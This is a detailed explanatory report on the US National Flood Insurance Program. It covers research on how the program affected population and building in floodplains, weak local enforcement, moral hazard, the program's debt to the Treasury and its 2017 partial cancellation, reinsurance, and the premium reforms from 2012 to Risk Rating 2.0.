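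FEMA's regional offices used widely different criteria to decide which communities got detailed maps first. Some undeveloped places with little flood risk got their maps before more dangerous ones. Peralta and Scott treated this haphazard timing as a natural experiment. Using tax returns from 1990 to 2011, they compared population changes in counties whose communities had just received detailed maps with changes in counties still waiting for them.

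Population rose by 4 to 5 percent after the maps arrived, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Most of the increase came from residents who stayed when they would otherwise have left. The estimated effect on arrivals was about 3 percent, but it was too imprecise to be sure of. The effect on population was larger in counties that flooded more often, with each additional flood in an average year adding about 3.6 percent. In counties with no history of flooding, the program had no significant effect.

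From these estimates, Peralta and Scott calculate that the program increased the number of people exposed to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans by 6.6 percent and to Hurricane Harvey in Houston by 14 percent. These figures are much less certain than the main result because they apply an average relationship across many counties to two cities. The suggestion that damage rose by the same percentages also assumes that the extra residents lived in houses as exposed as everyone else's.

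The size of the main effect calls for some caution. About 6 percent of residents leave their county in a typical year. To raise the population by 5 percent, the program would have had to do something like reduce that share to about 5 percent for five years. Yet GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* (2026) reports that 86 percent of high-risk properties have no flood insurance. More properties may have been insured during the study years, and people without a policy could still benefit if the availability of insurance made their homes easier to sell. But the estimate may also include other effects of joining the program, such as keeping access to disaster aid.

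Peralta and Scott acknowledge they cannot separate the effect of low prices from the effect of making insurance available at all. Communities with rough maps could already join the emergency program, so part of the change they measured was a move to higher coverage limits. When the beachfront towns in Cordes and Yezer's study made that move, building did not increase further.

### What the building rules did

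Joining the program brought building rules as well as insurance, and the rules could discourage construction. To measure the rules' effect, Ostriker and Russo digitized some of the first flood maps for parts of 11 Florida counties and compared land just inside the flood zones with land just outside. Early mapmakers worked from crude elevation data, so land on the two sides was often much alike. The two sides had also looked alike before the rules took effect, so any later difference between them was likely to come from the rules.

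Decades later, development was 9 percent lower just inside the boundaries than just outside. The rules also increased the share of new houses with raised floors by 27 percentage points. In a later summary for the London School of Economics, Ostriker and Russo (2023) estimated that the rules had reduced new floodplain development by almost a fifth over 40 years.

The economists then built a model of the housing market and estimated that the rules reduced expected flood damage by 60 percent. About a quarter of the reduction came from building in safer places, and the rest from raising houses that people still built in flood zones. Raising a house was expensive, adding about 25 percent to the cost of building it.

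The rules were also poorly targeted because they applied equally across each flood zone, which made them too strict in its safer parts and too weak in the most dangerous ones. Ostriker and Russo estimate that the rules achieved at most a tenth of the possible gain to society, after subtracting the costs to builders and buyers. A charge that matched each house's flood risk would have done much better, worth more than $2,700 for each new house. A full-risk premium could work as such a charge if everyone had to buy insurance.

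This study compares land under strict rules with land under looser ones, and it shows that the strict rules reduced building in flood zones. Federal flood insurance was available on both sides of the boundary, so the comparison doesn't show whether the program as a whole reduced building. FEMA estimates that its standards now prevent almost $2.4 billion of flood damage a year. Using that figure to judge the whole program would require subtracting the damage to any buildings that would not exist without the insurance.

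### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Peralta and Scott counted people who filed tax returns in a county, which leaves out owners of vacation homes, while the permit studies counted new houses. A family that stays in a flood-prone county adds to its population without needing a new house. Some flood-prone counties are also inland, so population could rise there while construction slowed near the sea.

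The balance between insurance and rules probably also varied by place. On the coast, new houses had to stand on strong piles above the expected flood, with the space underneath left open or enclosed by walls that would break away. A builder on the edge of an inland floodplain might face few extra costs. The program could therefore encourage building inland and discourage it on the coast, as the Florida study found. This explanation is plausible, but the Georgia results do not fit it well.

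The research supports the view that the program helped keep people in some flood-prone counties and changed where and how they built, but it does not support a single national figure for the extra building or the claim that low premiums were the main cause. To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need to compare places where premiums changed but access to insurance and the building rules stayed the same.

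### Local governments and the rules

Federal flood insurance may also create moral hazard for local governments. A town that approves new houses on a floodplain collects property taxes from them every year, while the NFIP and federal disaster aid pay for much of the damage if a flood comes. Officials therefore have a reason to allow more building than they would if the town had to pay for that damage.

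Congress wanted the program to reduce building in risky places. Two law review articles, Klein's *The National Flood Insurance Program at Fifty* (2019) and *Federal Flood Policy & Maladaptation* (2025), argue that it intended the insurance to prompt state and local governments to control floodplain building. But the federal standards have legal force only where those governments adopt and enforce them, as the Congressional Research Service specialist Horn (2026) explains in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*.

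Many local governments did not enforce flood protection rules. Planetizen's *Where cities flout flood protection rules public still subsidizes insurance* (2020) summarizes a New York Times investigation that used FEMA data to identify as many as 250,000 policies on buildings that broke the rules. Those buildings had produced more than $1 billion in flood claims.

Federal supervision was weak from early on. GAO found in 1982 that FEMA visited too few communities, chose them poorly and did not evaluate what its inspectors learned. When FEMA tried to clarify its rules on enclosing the space beneath raised houses, the White House budget office blocked the change as an intrusion into local affairs.

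Flood maps may also have been changed to accommodate development. *The Shape of Regulation* (Ostriker and Russo, 2025) tracks Florida's maps over 40 years and finds that the outlines of flood zones became more irregular, mainly in heavily developed areas. Changes in flood risk from protective work did not explain the pattern. Owners can ask FEMA to remove their property from a flood zone, either because the map is wrong or because they have raised the land with soil, and each successful request makes the zone's outline more irregular. The pattern is consistent with local pressure to loosen the rules, though it does not show who applied that pressure.

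None of this proves that federal insurance made local governments more permissive. Towns wanted growth before 1968, and some officials told GAO the rules were hard to enforce. But interviewees said the construction standards made communities more confident about allowing building on floodplains. The rules could therefore make each house safer while making officials more willing to approve it. To find out which effect was larger, researchers would need to compare permits in similar towns with and without federal insurance.

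### Do insured owners take less care?

Owners with cheap insurance have less to gain from protecting their homes. Suppose an old house has an expected loss of $4,000 a year, and raising it would reduce that to $1,000. An owner who pays a full-risk premium would save $3,000 a year, again ignoring expenses. An owner who pays a discounted premium of $1,600 would save only $600 a year, even if the raised house qualified for its new full-risk rate. Raising a house usually costs more than $30,000, according to Horn. At $30,000, the work would pay for itself in 10 years for the first owner and in 50 for the second.

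Besides adjusting prices, insurers can monitor their customers, require precautions or refuse coverage, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article on insuring AI developers. The NFIP could not refuse to insure a property on the grounds that it kept flooding.

Comparing insured and uninsured households can be misleading about moral hazard, because careful people may be the most likely to buy insurance, a pattern economists call advantageous selection. In a hypothetical floodplain with 100 cautious owners and 100 carefree ones, 60 percent of the cautious owners and 10 percent of the carefree ones would flood-proof their homes if they had no insurance. With insurance, those shares would fall to 50 percent and 5 percent.

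Suppose 80 of the cautious owners and 20 of the carefree ones buy a policy. Among the 100 insured owners, 41 flood-proof their homes (40 cautious and one carefree). Among the 100 uninsured owners, 20 do. In a survey, insured owners would appear about twice as likely to take precautions, even though insurance had made both types less careful. Researchers can better estimate the effect of insurance by following the same owners before and after they buy it, or by comparing owners with similar attitudes to risk.

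Many owners seem to undervalue protection for reasons that have little to do with their own insurance. In Ostriker and Russo's study, Florida buyers would not pay extra for a raised house, even though it was less likely to flood. Even buyers who planned to insure should have valued the elevation, since a raised house has a lower full-risk premium. Some buyers may have underestimated the danger, and others may have expected government aid.

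The same problem appears in other countries. *Public-Private Partnership in the Management of Natural Disasters* (Perazzini, 2020) reviews public disaster insurers and finds that many offer discounts to owners who strengthen their homes, with mixed results. Most insurers leave the decision to the owners, who may not think the work is worth its cost. Countries with more binding requirements have had greater participation.

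### Rebuilding in the same place

After a flood, an insurance payment makes it easier to repair a house where it stands. The program tries to get buildings improved during repairs. If a flood substantially damages a building, local rules require the owner to rebuild it to current standards, even if it did not have to meet them before. Policies include up to $30,000 toward meeting those standards, for example by raising or moving the house.

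The rule often has limited effect. The payment usually does not cover the cost of raising a house, and a building that suffers many small floods may never count as substantially damaged. Communities can adopt a separate rule that requires owners to improve buildings that flood repeatedly, but some have not adopted it or do not enforce it. In those communities, an owner can repair the same damage several times without making the house safer.

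Insurance can even discourage owners from saving a house that is about to be lost. The NPR investigation *You'd expect homeowners to save their stuff* (Hersher, Kellman and Arcuri, 2026) found that many coastal owners had no financial choice but to let their homes collapse.

Other owners stay because they cannot afford to leave. García (2026), in *Federal flood insurance carries 2 moral hazards*, argues that the program makes living by the water cheaper for wealthier owners, while many poorer families cannot afford enough coverage. In low-income neighborhoods, an estimated 90 percent or more of households are underinsured, and their uninsured flood losses often exceed a fifth of their yearly income. After a flood, such a family may have to repair what it can and stay in the same house, and higher premiums alone would not help it move.

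García recommends grants to protect homes, buyouts at fair market value, and help for families to relocate. But federal money for such projects has become scarce. Horn told Congress in March 2026 that FEMA had awarded no new flood mitigation grants for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 under the program reserved for NFIP communities. A separate program, which helps states reduce future damage after a disaster, had not been approved for any new major disaster since March 18, 2025.

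## 2005 to 2025: the debt to the Treasury and its partial cancellation

The NFIP began 2005 with no debt and no reserve that could pay for a catastrophe. By September 2006 it owed the Treasury almost $17 billion. Despite some repayments and a partial cancellation, it owes more today than it did in 2006.

### How the program pays when premiums run out

FEMA pays flood claims from a fund that holds customers' premiums and fees. It can also draw on a reserve fund, funded by an extra charge on policies. If both run low, FEMA can borrow from the Treasury, and the program must repay the loan with interest from later premiums.

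Congress limits how much the program may owe the Treasury at one time. This limit, called the program's borrowing authority, is now $30.425 billion. If the program repays $1 billion, it can borrow that amount again, but once it reaches the limit it cannot borrow more, even if it has claims to pay.

The President must also approve each round of borrowing. In February 2025 the President approved $6 billion, and FEMA borrowed $2 billion of it, according to OpenOMB's *National Flood Insurance Fund*, a copy of the White House budget office's spending instructions for fiscal year 2026. FEMA can borrow the other $4 billion under that approval but would need a new one for the last $3.9 billion.

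If Congress lets the program's authority lapse, its borrowing limit drops to $1 billion. This happened during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*. The program already owed more than $22 billion, so it could not borrow more. In a lapse, FEMA pays claims as premiums come in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* Luckily, by the end of December 2025, FEMA had paid only about $19 million in claims for the fiscal year that began in October.

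Congress designed the NFIP to borrow after a disaster, whereas private insurers must hold capital in advance. In September 2025 the program's two funds held about $1.74 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). That was roughly 13 cents for every $100 of the program's $1.3 trillion or so in coverage. FEMA acknowledges that the program cannot pay for several catastrophes in one year without outside help.

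Holding little capital keeps the NFIP's premiums down. Suppose a private company with 4.5 million flood policies held $20 billion in safe bonds to cover losses in a very bad year. If its investors wanted a return 5 percentage points higher than the bonds paid, the company would need another $1 billion a year, or about $220 per policy. NFIP premiums don't include this charge. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for private insurers, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the program pays no taxes, has no cost of capital and still underprices its coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) quotes this testimony.

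Gordon represents companies that would have to charge more than the NFIP does, but part of the program's advantage is real, because the federal government can borrow cheaply after a flood, while a company has to pay investors every year to keep money ready. Borrowing can therefore be a sensible way to pay for rare disasters if premiums in ordinary years are high enough to repay the loans.

### The balance from 1980 to 2026

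The program's first borrowing limit was $250 million. Congress raised it to $500 million in 1973, or $1 billion with the President's approval, and to $1.5 billion in 1996.

Taxpayers paid off some of the program's loans long before 2017. The program owed about $917 million at the end of fiscal year 1980. Congress appropriated money between 1980 and 1985 to repay the debt, and the balance reached zero in 1985. The program borrowed again in the 1990s and owed $917 million in 1997. It repaid that debt by June 2001. It then borrowed another $600 million before the end of that fiscal year and finished repaying it in fiscal year 2003.

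When Hurricanes Katrina, Rita and Wilma struck in 2005, customers were paying just over $2 billion a year in premiums, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony. In fiscal year 2006, FEMA borrowed about $16.6 billion from the Treasury, or roughly eight years of premiums. Congress raised the program's borrowing limit three times in about six months, starting with an increase to $3.5 billion in September 2005 under Public Law 109-65.

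The table shows the debt from then on, in billions of dollars. All figures except the September 2005 limit are from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | What had happened | Debt | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | The program had repaid its earlier loans | 0 | 1.5 |
| September 2005 | Katrina had struck a month before | 0.225 | 3.5 |
| September 2006 | Loans for Katrina, Rita and Wilma | 16.885 | 20.775 |
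| September 2009 | Further loans | 19.000 | 20.775 |
| September 2012 | Repayments of $1.25 billion | 17.750 | 20.725 |
| September 2013 | Loans of $6.25 billion after Hurricane Sandy | 24.000 | 30.425 |
| September 2014 | Repayment of $1 billion | 23.000 | 30.425 |
| January 2017 | Loan of $1.6 billion | 24.600 | 30.425 |
| September 22, 2017 | Loan of $5.825 billion after Hurricane Harvey | 30.425 | 30.425 |
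| October 26, 2017 | Congress cancelled $16 billion | 14.425 | 30.425 |
| November 9, 2017 | Loan of $6.1 billion for Harvey, Irma and Maria | 20.525 | 30.425 |
| February 10, 2025 | Loan of $2 billion | 22.525 | 30.425 |

In January 2017, the program borrowed both to cover flood losses and to make repayments on its earlier loans.

FEMA took the 2025 loan after Hurricanes Helene and Milton. In late January 2025, the program had $615 million available for claims. FEMA expected Helene to cost the program between $6.4 billion and $7.4 billion, and Milton between $1.2 billion and $2.9 billion, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2025).

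The balance appears not to have changed since then. The Congressional Research Service still put it at $22.525 billion in March 2026, and the budget office's instructions for fiscal year 2026 list the remaining $7.9 billion as unused.

The program has borrowed about $41.4 billion since the start of fiscal year 2005. It has repaid about $2.9 billion, and Congress has cancelled $16 billion. *Flood Risk Mitigation*, Cackley's (2026) testimony on behalf of GAO, gives a lower figure of $38.5 billion borrowed since 2005. That equals the current debt plus the cancelled amount, so it seems to leave out loans the program has repaid.

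### What Congress did in 2017

By mid-October 2017 the program had reached its borrowing limit, and FEMA warned that it could run out of money in the week of October 23. Claims from Harvey, Irma and Maria were still arriving. The Trump administration asked Congress to cancel some of the debt so that FEMA could borrow again, as Insurance Journal (2017) reported.

Congress could have raised the borrowing limit instead, as it had after Katrina and Sandy. Adding $16 billion to the limit would have made as much room for new loans as cancelling $16 billion of debt, but the program would still have owed the old loans. Cancellation moved their cost to taxpayers and, at an interest rate of 3 percent, saved the program about $480 million a year.

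The cancellation in October 2017 shifted the cost of the canceled debt from policyholders, who had been supposed to repay it, to taxpayers. It saved the federal government as a whole no money, because the Treasury had already paid out the cash and FEMA had passed it on to flood victims. The appropriations of the 1980s had much the same effect, since Congress gave the program money that the program then returned to the Treasury. But an appropriation shows up as spending when Congress votes for it, whereas with a cancellation the government acknowledges a loss on money that left the Treasury years earlier.

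### Why the debt persists

Most of what the program has paid toward its debt has gone to interest. After the 2005 storms it paid close to $700 million a year in interest for three years, according to FEMA. The yearly cost fell with interest rates after 2008, even though the debt grew, but it later rose again because the program had to refinance its old loans at then-current rates. By October 2023 interest was accruing at $1.7 million a day, or about $619 million a year, which is about $138 for each of the program's 4.5 million policies.

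By early 2025 the program had paid $6.17 billion in interest since 2005 and repaid $2.82 billion of principal. Together these payments averaged about $450 million a year.

Paying off the debt would take much more. If the program made equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, each would be:

payment = debt × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)^−years)

Repaying a debt of $22.525 billion in equal yearly payments over 30 years at 3 percent interest would cost about $1.15 billion a year. In the first year, $676 million of that would go to interest and $473 million would reduce the debt. At 4 percent, the yearly payment would be about $1.3 billion.

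The program would therefore need an average surplus of $1.15 billion a year for 30 years, after paying for its disasters. That is a quarter of the $4.6 billion it collects each year, or about $255 per current policy. One season like 2005 or 2017 could undo a decade or more of these payments.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Financial Soundness and Affordability* (2017) that premiums on the policies in force in August 2016 fell $1.4 billion short of the program's expected yearly costs, mainly because of shortfalls in coastal counties.

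The program would have to improve its yearly result by $2.55 billion to move from a shortfall of $1.4 billion to a surplus of $1.15 billion. That figure may count interest on the debt twice, because the repayment figure includes it and expected costs can include it too. Without the first year's interest, the improvement needed would be about $1.9 billion. Either way, no plausible run of years with low flood losses would be enough without higher premiums.

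Premiums have risen since then, but GAO still expects a large gap. It estimated that discounts would cost the program $2.7 billion in 2023 and $26.7 billion in total by 2037, as premiums slowly rise to cover the full risk. That total is larger than the current debt. GAO compared what customers pay with the full-risk premiums under FEMA's newer pricing method, so its figures measure something slightly different from the CBO's.

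The debt also falls on fewer people. The number of policies dropped from 5.5 million in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2026, according to GAO. Over the same period, the debt per policy rose from about $3,400 to about $5,000. Only current and future policyholders have to repay the debt, so an owner who moves to a private insurer stops contributing. The owners most likely to find a cheaper private policy are those at low risk, whose premiums help pay for everyone else. Adding $255 to every bill would give more of them a reason to leave.

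The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern in August 2026 about a proposal to move policies to private companies. The transfer could reduce the NFIP's exposure to floods, but it could also leave the program with the riskiest properties and less revenue to repay its loans.

### Subsidies or one extreme year

GAO reported in 2023 that the program's long focus on affordability had kept premiums too low for the risk, leaving too little revenue to pay claims and eventually leading to heavy borrowing. Soon after Katrina, the Congressional Budget Office had found that about 1.2 million customers were paying less than their full-risk premium and that the program needed another $1.3 billion a year to cover its expected claims over the long run. Including payments on the new debt, the annual gap was more than $2 billion.

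FEMA attributes the debt more to catastrophes. It says the program repaid all its loans with interest before Katrina, and that the losses of 2005 left a debt the program was never structured to pay off. Those losses exceeded all the program's earlier claims combined, as the Congressional Budget Office noted in 2009. But FEMA's account of the earlier loans is incomplete, because Congress provided money to repay the debts of the early 1980s.

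These explanations overlap. A full-risk premium includes a share of rare catastrophes, so earlier premiums should have covered part of the cost of an extreme year. Officials estimated that customers with discounted premiums paid $780 million too little in fiscal year 1991. If those customers had paid that extra amount every year from 1991 to 2004, none had cancelled, and FEMA had saved it all, the program would have entered 2005 with about $11 billion, before interest. That is two-thirds of what it borrowed in fiscal year 2006.

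This is a generous estimate, since some owners would have dropped their policies. It also depends on when the disaster came. If the storms of 2005 had struck in 1995, the same extra premiums would have raised less than $4 billion. Higher premiums would have reduced the debt but not prevented it.

The program owed the Treasury $17.36 billion at the end of fiscal year 2008. Since then it has borrowed about $21 billion more than it has repaid. This later borrowing covered several different disasters, so a single extreme year cannot explain it. Losses on that scale have come often enough that an insurer should expect them and charge for them. Cackley cites both major floods since 2005 and an emphasis on affordable premiums, which fits the record better than either cause alone.

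By 2017 the larger pricing error was in rates that FEMA believed to be sufficient, not in the openly discounted ones. Of the $1.4 billion shortfall that the CBO estimated, about $1.1 billion arose because FEMA's method of setting premiums underestimated claims, according to Carrier Management (2017), an insurance trade publication. Only about $300 million came from discounts, because surcharges on customers covered the rest of their cost. Ending the discounts would therefore have left most of the shortfall in place.

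### The dispute over cancellation

People who oppose writing off the debt argue that the program should pay its own way. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Re-Assessment Of Flood Insurance Liabilities Opens Opportunities For Reform*, published before the cancellation, criticized a program meant to finance itself for shielding owners in high-risk areas from the cost of their risk. The group expected Congress to raise the borrowing limit and wanted any extension of the program to come with financial reforms.

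The same reasoning counts against cancellation. A growing debt gives Congress evidence each year that premiums are too low, and interest payments make the cost visible. Writing off the debt removes that evidence without changing the prices. Members who favor cheap flood insurance may also conclude that taxpayers will pay again next time.

FEMA argues that the NFIP cannot repay its debt. In a FEMA statement in October 2023, David Maurstad, who then ran the program, called the debt "a vicious cycle that will only end with cancellation of the debt" and said the interest would be better spent on helping policyholders rebuild. The repayment figures support the claim that the program cannot clear its debt at anything like its current prices. If so, canceling the debt would acknowledge a loss the Treasury has already suffered.

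It is also hard to see whose decisions the debt could improve. A family that buys a house in Ohio in 2026 pays interest on claims from Louisiana in 2005 and cannot change those claims. FEMA cannot raise premiums faster than the law allows. Any useful pressure has to fall on Congress, but in 2014, when the program owed at least $23 billion, Congress softened its plan for higher premiums. FEMA began pricing each property separately in 2021, after the partial cancellation. The events of 2014 and 2021 don't prove much about cause, but they give little support to the idea that a large debt leads to reform or that canceling one prevents it.

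The objection is stronger when a cancellation comes without any change in prices. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that GAO has recommended that Congress deal with both the existing debt, perhaps by cancelling it or changing the repayment terms, and the potential for future debt. GAO would replace limits on premium increases with help for people who cannot afford their premiums, and it would show the cost of that help in the federal budget. Such a plan would keep the cost of cheap insurance visible without charging today's customers for old floods. The 2017 cancellation relieved the program of $16 billion of debt but did not address the expected yearly shortfall.

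The cancellation came too late to have caused any of the building described in the previous section, most of which dates from before 2000, although critics sometimes treat it as part of the moral hazard that drew people to floodplains. It could have influenced that building only if people had expected a rescue, and the appropriations of the 1980s did set a precedent for one.

But even a buyer who foresaw the cancellation would have gained little from it. Spread over roughly 5 million policies, $16 billion is about $3,200 each, which would rarely change where someone builds a house. Buyers could also trust FEMA to pay their claims without predicting what Congress would do about the debt. Expecting a rescue probably matters more to members of Congress and local officials, who can keep premiums low or approve new houses without having to repay the debt themselves.

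### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

FEMA has also tried to pass some of the risk to private investors. In January 2017 it made its first large purchase of reinsurance, which covered up to $1.042 billion in losses. The reinsurers agreed to pay 26 percent of the program's losses between $4 billion and $8 billion from a single flood. If a hurricane caused $6 billion in claims, they would pay 26 percent of the $2 billion above the $4 billion threshold, or $520 million.

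Harvey struck that August and caused more than $9 billion in claims, so FEMA collected the full amount. The payout was a good return on the first year's contract but small compared with the program's needs. FEMA borrowed another $11.9 billion between September 22 and November 9.

The program has since issued catastrophe bonds as well. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it. If a flood causes losses above an agreed level, they lose some or all of their money and the program uses it to pay claims. If no such flood comes before the bond expires, they get their money back. The program has to repay Treasury loans after a disaster, but not money from reinsurers or bondholders.

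The program could have claimed more than $1.9 billion from these arrangements for floods in 2024. A single named storm had to cause $7 billion in losses before the reinsurers paid anything, and one of the bonds had a threshold of $6 billion. FEMA's early estimate for Helene was $6.4 billion to $7.4 billion, so the final count would determine whether the reinsurers owed anything.

Because both thresholds apply to each storm separately, two hurricanes that each caused $5.9 billion in claims would cost the program $11.8 billion in one season, and it would collect nothing. It would have to use its small reserves and then borrow.

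The protection has also shrunk. For 2025 the program could have claimed at most $757.8 million, again only after a $7 billion loss, and no storm triggered a payment. FEMA issued no catastrophe bond that year. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no information on any purchase of protection for 2026.

Buying more reinsurance would not make up for low premiums. Reinsurers and bondholders charge for the losses they expect, plus a return for taking the risk, so over many years FEMA should expect to pay them more than it gets back. In exchange, it needs smaller loans after the worst storms. But FEMA would have to pay for the reinsurance out of the same low premiums, leaving less for ordinary claims and for repaying the Treasury.

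## 2012 to 2026: attempts to charge the full price and Congress's retreats

By the summer of 2012 the NFIP owed the Treasury almost $18 billion, and Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act to end many of the program's discounts. President Obama signed it on July 6, 2012. Congress undid much of the law less than two years later. FEMA has been raising premiums under a new pricing method since 2021, but limits that Congress set in 2014 slow the increases for most existing customers.

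### What the 2012 Act would have ended

At the end of 2012, about 1.1 million of the program's 5.6 million policies carried the pre-map subsidy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Efforts to Delay the Gradual Elimination of Flood Insurance Premium Subsidies*. About 253,000 of these covered second homes, businesses and buildings that had flooded repeatedly. Their premiums would rise by 25 percent a year until they reached the full-risk level. An owner paying 40 percent of the full price would pay nearly the full price after four increases.

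Another 578,000 discounted policies covered people's main homes. These owners could keep the discount until they sold the house, let the policy lapse, suffered severe and repeated flood losses, or bought a new policy, according to FEMA's customer fact sheet, *Biggert Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012* (2013). Anyone who bought such a house would owe the full-risk premium. The last 244,000 discounted policies, on condominiums and other multifamily buildings, would keep the discount until FEMA worked out how to remove it.

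The Act also ended grandfathered rates. When a new flood map showed a higher risk, the premium would rise to the full-risk level in five equal yearly steps. For the couple in the earlier example, who pay $500 when the right price is $2,000, the premium would have risen by $300 a year for five years.

Congress also addressed some less visible causes of low premiums by telling FEMA to count catastrophic years when averaging past losses and by raising the general limit on yearly premium increases from 10 to 20 percent. It created the reserve fund, with a target of 1 percent of the program's total insured value. GAO put that target at $12.8 billion for fiscal year 2022, more than seven times what the program's two funds held in September 2025.

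Supporters argued that owners should know their risk and pay for it, especially since older buildings caused a disproportionate share of the losses. Opponents replied that the Act offered people who could not afford the new premiums only a study. FEMA was supposed to report within 270 days on ways to help them, but the National Academies committee assigned the analysis began work on January 30, 2014, a year after the first increases.

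### The reaction after Sandy

Hurricane Sandy struck New York and New Jersey less than four months after Obama signed the Act. FEMA then published new maps of expected flood heights for parts of that coast, and many owners who were still repairing their homes learned that their official flood risk had risen and that their premiums would too. Homeowners in New Jersey started a group called Stop FEMA Now. In Louisiana, the business organization Greater New Orleans, Inc. led a national coalition that lobbied to delay the premium increases.

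The National Association of Realtors (NAR) had supported the 2012 Act and said it still wanted to phase out the discounts gradually. But its *Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act*, a page explaining why it backed changes, accused FEMA of botching the job. It complained of $30,000 premiums that FEMA had not mentioned to Congress before the vote or disclosed until a year after many people had bought their homes. Realtors had a financial reason to object because they earn money from home sales, but the dates support part of the complaint. The Act applied to houses bought from July 6, 2012, and many buyers took over a discounted policy, then lost the discount at their first renewal after October 1, 2013.

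FEMA could not have given Congress reliable figures for these houses, because a full-risk premium depended on the building's elevation, which FEMA had generally not collected from customers with discounted rates. Owners now had to supply an elevation certificate, usually prepared by a surveyor, to find out what they owed.

Most increases would have been far smaller than the ones in the news. Discounted premiums averaged about $1,230 at October 2011 rates. If owners were still paying 38 percent of the full price, as they had in 2000, the average full-risk premium would have been about $3,200. That would still have been a serious increase for a family on an ordinary income.

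It also helps explain why owners who had kept their discount were alarmed. The Act left their premiums alone for the time being but made their homes harder to sell, because a buyer who has to pay $2,000 more a year for insurance will offer less for the house. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent increase of that size would lower the price by about $40,000.

The benefits of the reform were spread much more thinly. The extra $1.3 billion a year that the program needed after Katrina comes to about $11 per American household. Few people will write to Congress over that amount, but someone facing a $40,000 loss has good reason to.

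Congress retreated in stages, beginning in January 2014, when it barred FEMA from ending grandfathered rates that fiscal year. Later that month the Senate passed a bill to delay other increases until FEMA proposed a way to make premiums affordable and certified that its mapping methods were sound. The House preferred a different bill, sponsored by Michael Grimm, whose district included flooded parts of Staten Island. Maxine Waters, one of the two members the 2012 Act was named after, supported Grimm's bill.

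The House passed an early version of the 2012 reforms in 2011 by 406 votes to 22. In March 2014 it voted 306 to 91 for the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act, which reversed many of those reforms. The Senate passed the Act 72 to 22, and Obama signed it on March 21.

### What the 2014 Act restored

The new law restored grandfathered rates and the discount for buyers of older homes. It also ordered refunds for many who had already paid more. The table compares the two laws.

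| Customer | 2012 Act | 2014 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of an older second home or business | Premium rises 25% a year to the full price | No change |
| Owner living in an older home | Keeps the discount until a sale or lapse | Premium rises every year, by at least 5% |
| Buyer of an older home | Pays the full price | Can keep the seller's discount, with the same yearly increases |
| Owner whose new flood map shows a higher risk | Reaches the full price in five years | Keeps the grandfathered rate |

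The 2014 Act also limited premium increases to 18 percent a year for most policies. For some groups of policies, including those on older buildings, the average increase could not exceed 15 percent.

Congress retreated only partly. The 2012 Act would have let people in older homes keep their discount for as long as they lived there and didn't let their coverage lapse, while the 2014 Act required yearly premium increases until the discount was gone. But at the minimum increase of 5 percent a year, an owner paying 38 percent of the full price would take about 20 years to reach the full price, even if it never changed. At 15 percent a year, it would take seven.

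To replace some of the lost money, Congress added a yearly surcharge of $25 for main homes and $250 for other properties. Every customer pays it, including those already paying a full-risk premium. It resembles the old practice of using one group's premiums to cover another group's discount, except that the surcharge appears on customers' bills.

FEMA raised premiums by an average of 6 to 11 percent each year from 2015 to 2021, according to GAO. Even at 6 percent a year, premiums would have grown by half over those seven years. But FEMA still didn't know the right price for many of the properties it insured, so it couldn't tell which customers were already paying it.

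### Risk Rating 2.0

In October 2021 FEMA began using Risk Rating 2.0, its first new pricing method since the 1970s. It estimates a full-risk premium for each property. A property's flood zone no longer affects the premium, although flood maps still determine who must buy insurance and which building rules apply.

The new premium depends on several facts about the building:

- its distance from the coast, rivers and other sources of flooding, and its height compared with them
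- its foundation, construction, number of floors and the height of its first floor
- the location of machinery and equipment, such as a furnace
- the cost of rebuilding it, the amount of coverage and the deductible

Basing premiums partly on rebuilding cost corrected an old unfairness, in which owners of modest homes tended to pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. The program covers at most $250,000 of damage to a house, and it used to charge the same for that coverage whether the house was worth $250,000 or $5 million. Only a rare, severe flood would do $250,000 of damage to the cheaper house, but a much smaller flood could do that much to the expensive one.

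FEMA estimates the risk with catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate many possible floods and the damage each would do. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years of weather, and a house floods in 200 of them with average damage of $40,000. The total damage is $8 million, so the expected loss is $800 a year. A model can include disasters that have not happened in the few decades covered by the program's claims records. Private insurers have used such models since the 1980s.

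GAO describes how FEMA turned the results into premiums:

1. FEMA grouped similar single-family homes and ran them through several models, some from private companies and some built with data from other government agencies.
2. It added up the expected losses for the whole program, then added expenses, the cost of reinsurance and an allowance for the risk the program keeps.
3. It divided this total among customers according to the features of their properties.
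4. It compared the modeled losses with actual claims from 1992 to mid-2018 and made adjustments.

The models cover some kinds of flooding that the old rates left out, including heavy rain, coastal erosion and tsunamis. Their estimates are still uncertain, and FEMA combines several models because no single one handles every situation well.

In September 2021 FEMA believed that about 22 percent of its customers were paying less than the full price. The new pricing method put the share at 66 percent at the end of 2022. The median customer paid $689 a year, including fees and surcharges, while the median bill at full price was $1,288. About 9 percent of policies needed increases of 300 percent or more to reach the full price. The Gulf Coast states, which held 61 percent of all policies, were among the most underpriced.

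About 19 percent of customers received a premium decrease, which took effect as soon as they renewed. Reform is probably easier to defend when some people gain from it immediately. FEMA also introduced the method under its existing powers, so it did not need Congress to vote for higher premiums.

In June 2023 ten states and a number of local governments sued FEMA over the method in federal court in Louisiana, arguing that it conflicted with the program's purpose of offering insurance at reasonable rates and that FEMA had not given proper notice. In The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*, Representative Troy Carter of New Orleans said the program could calculate risk in many other ways and accused FEMA of abandoning its duty to keep insurance affordable.

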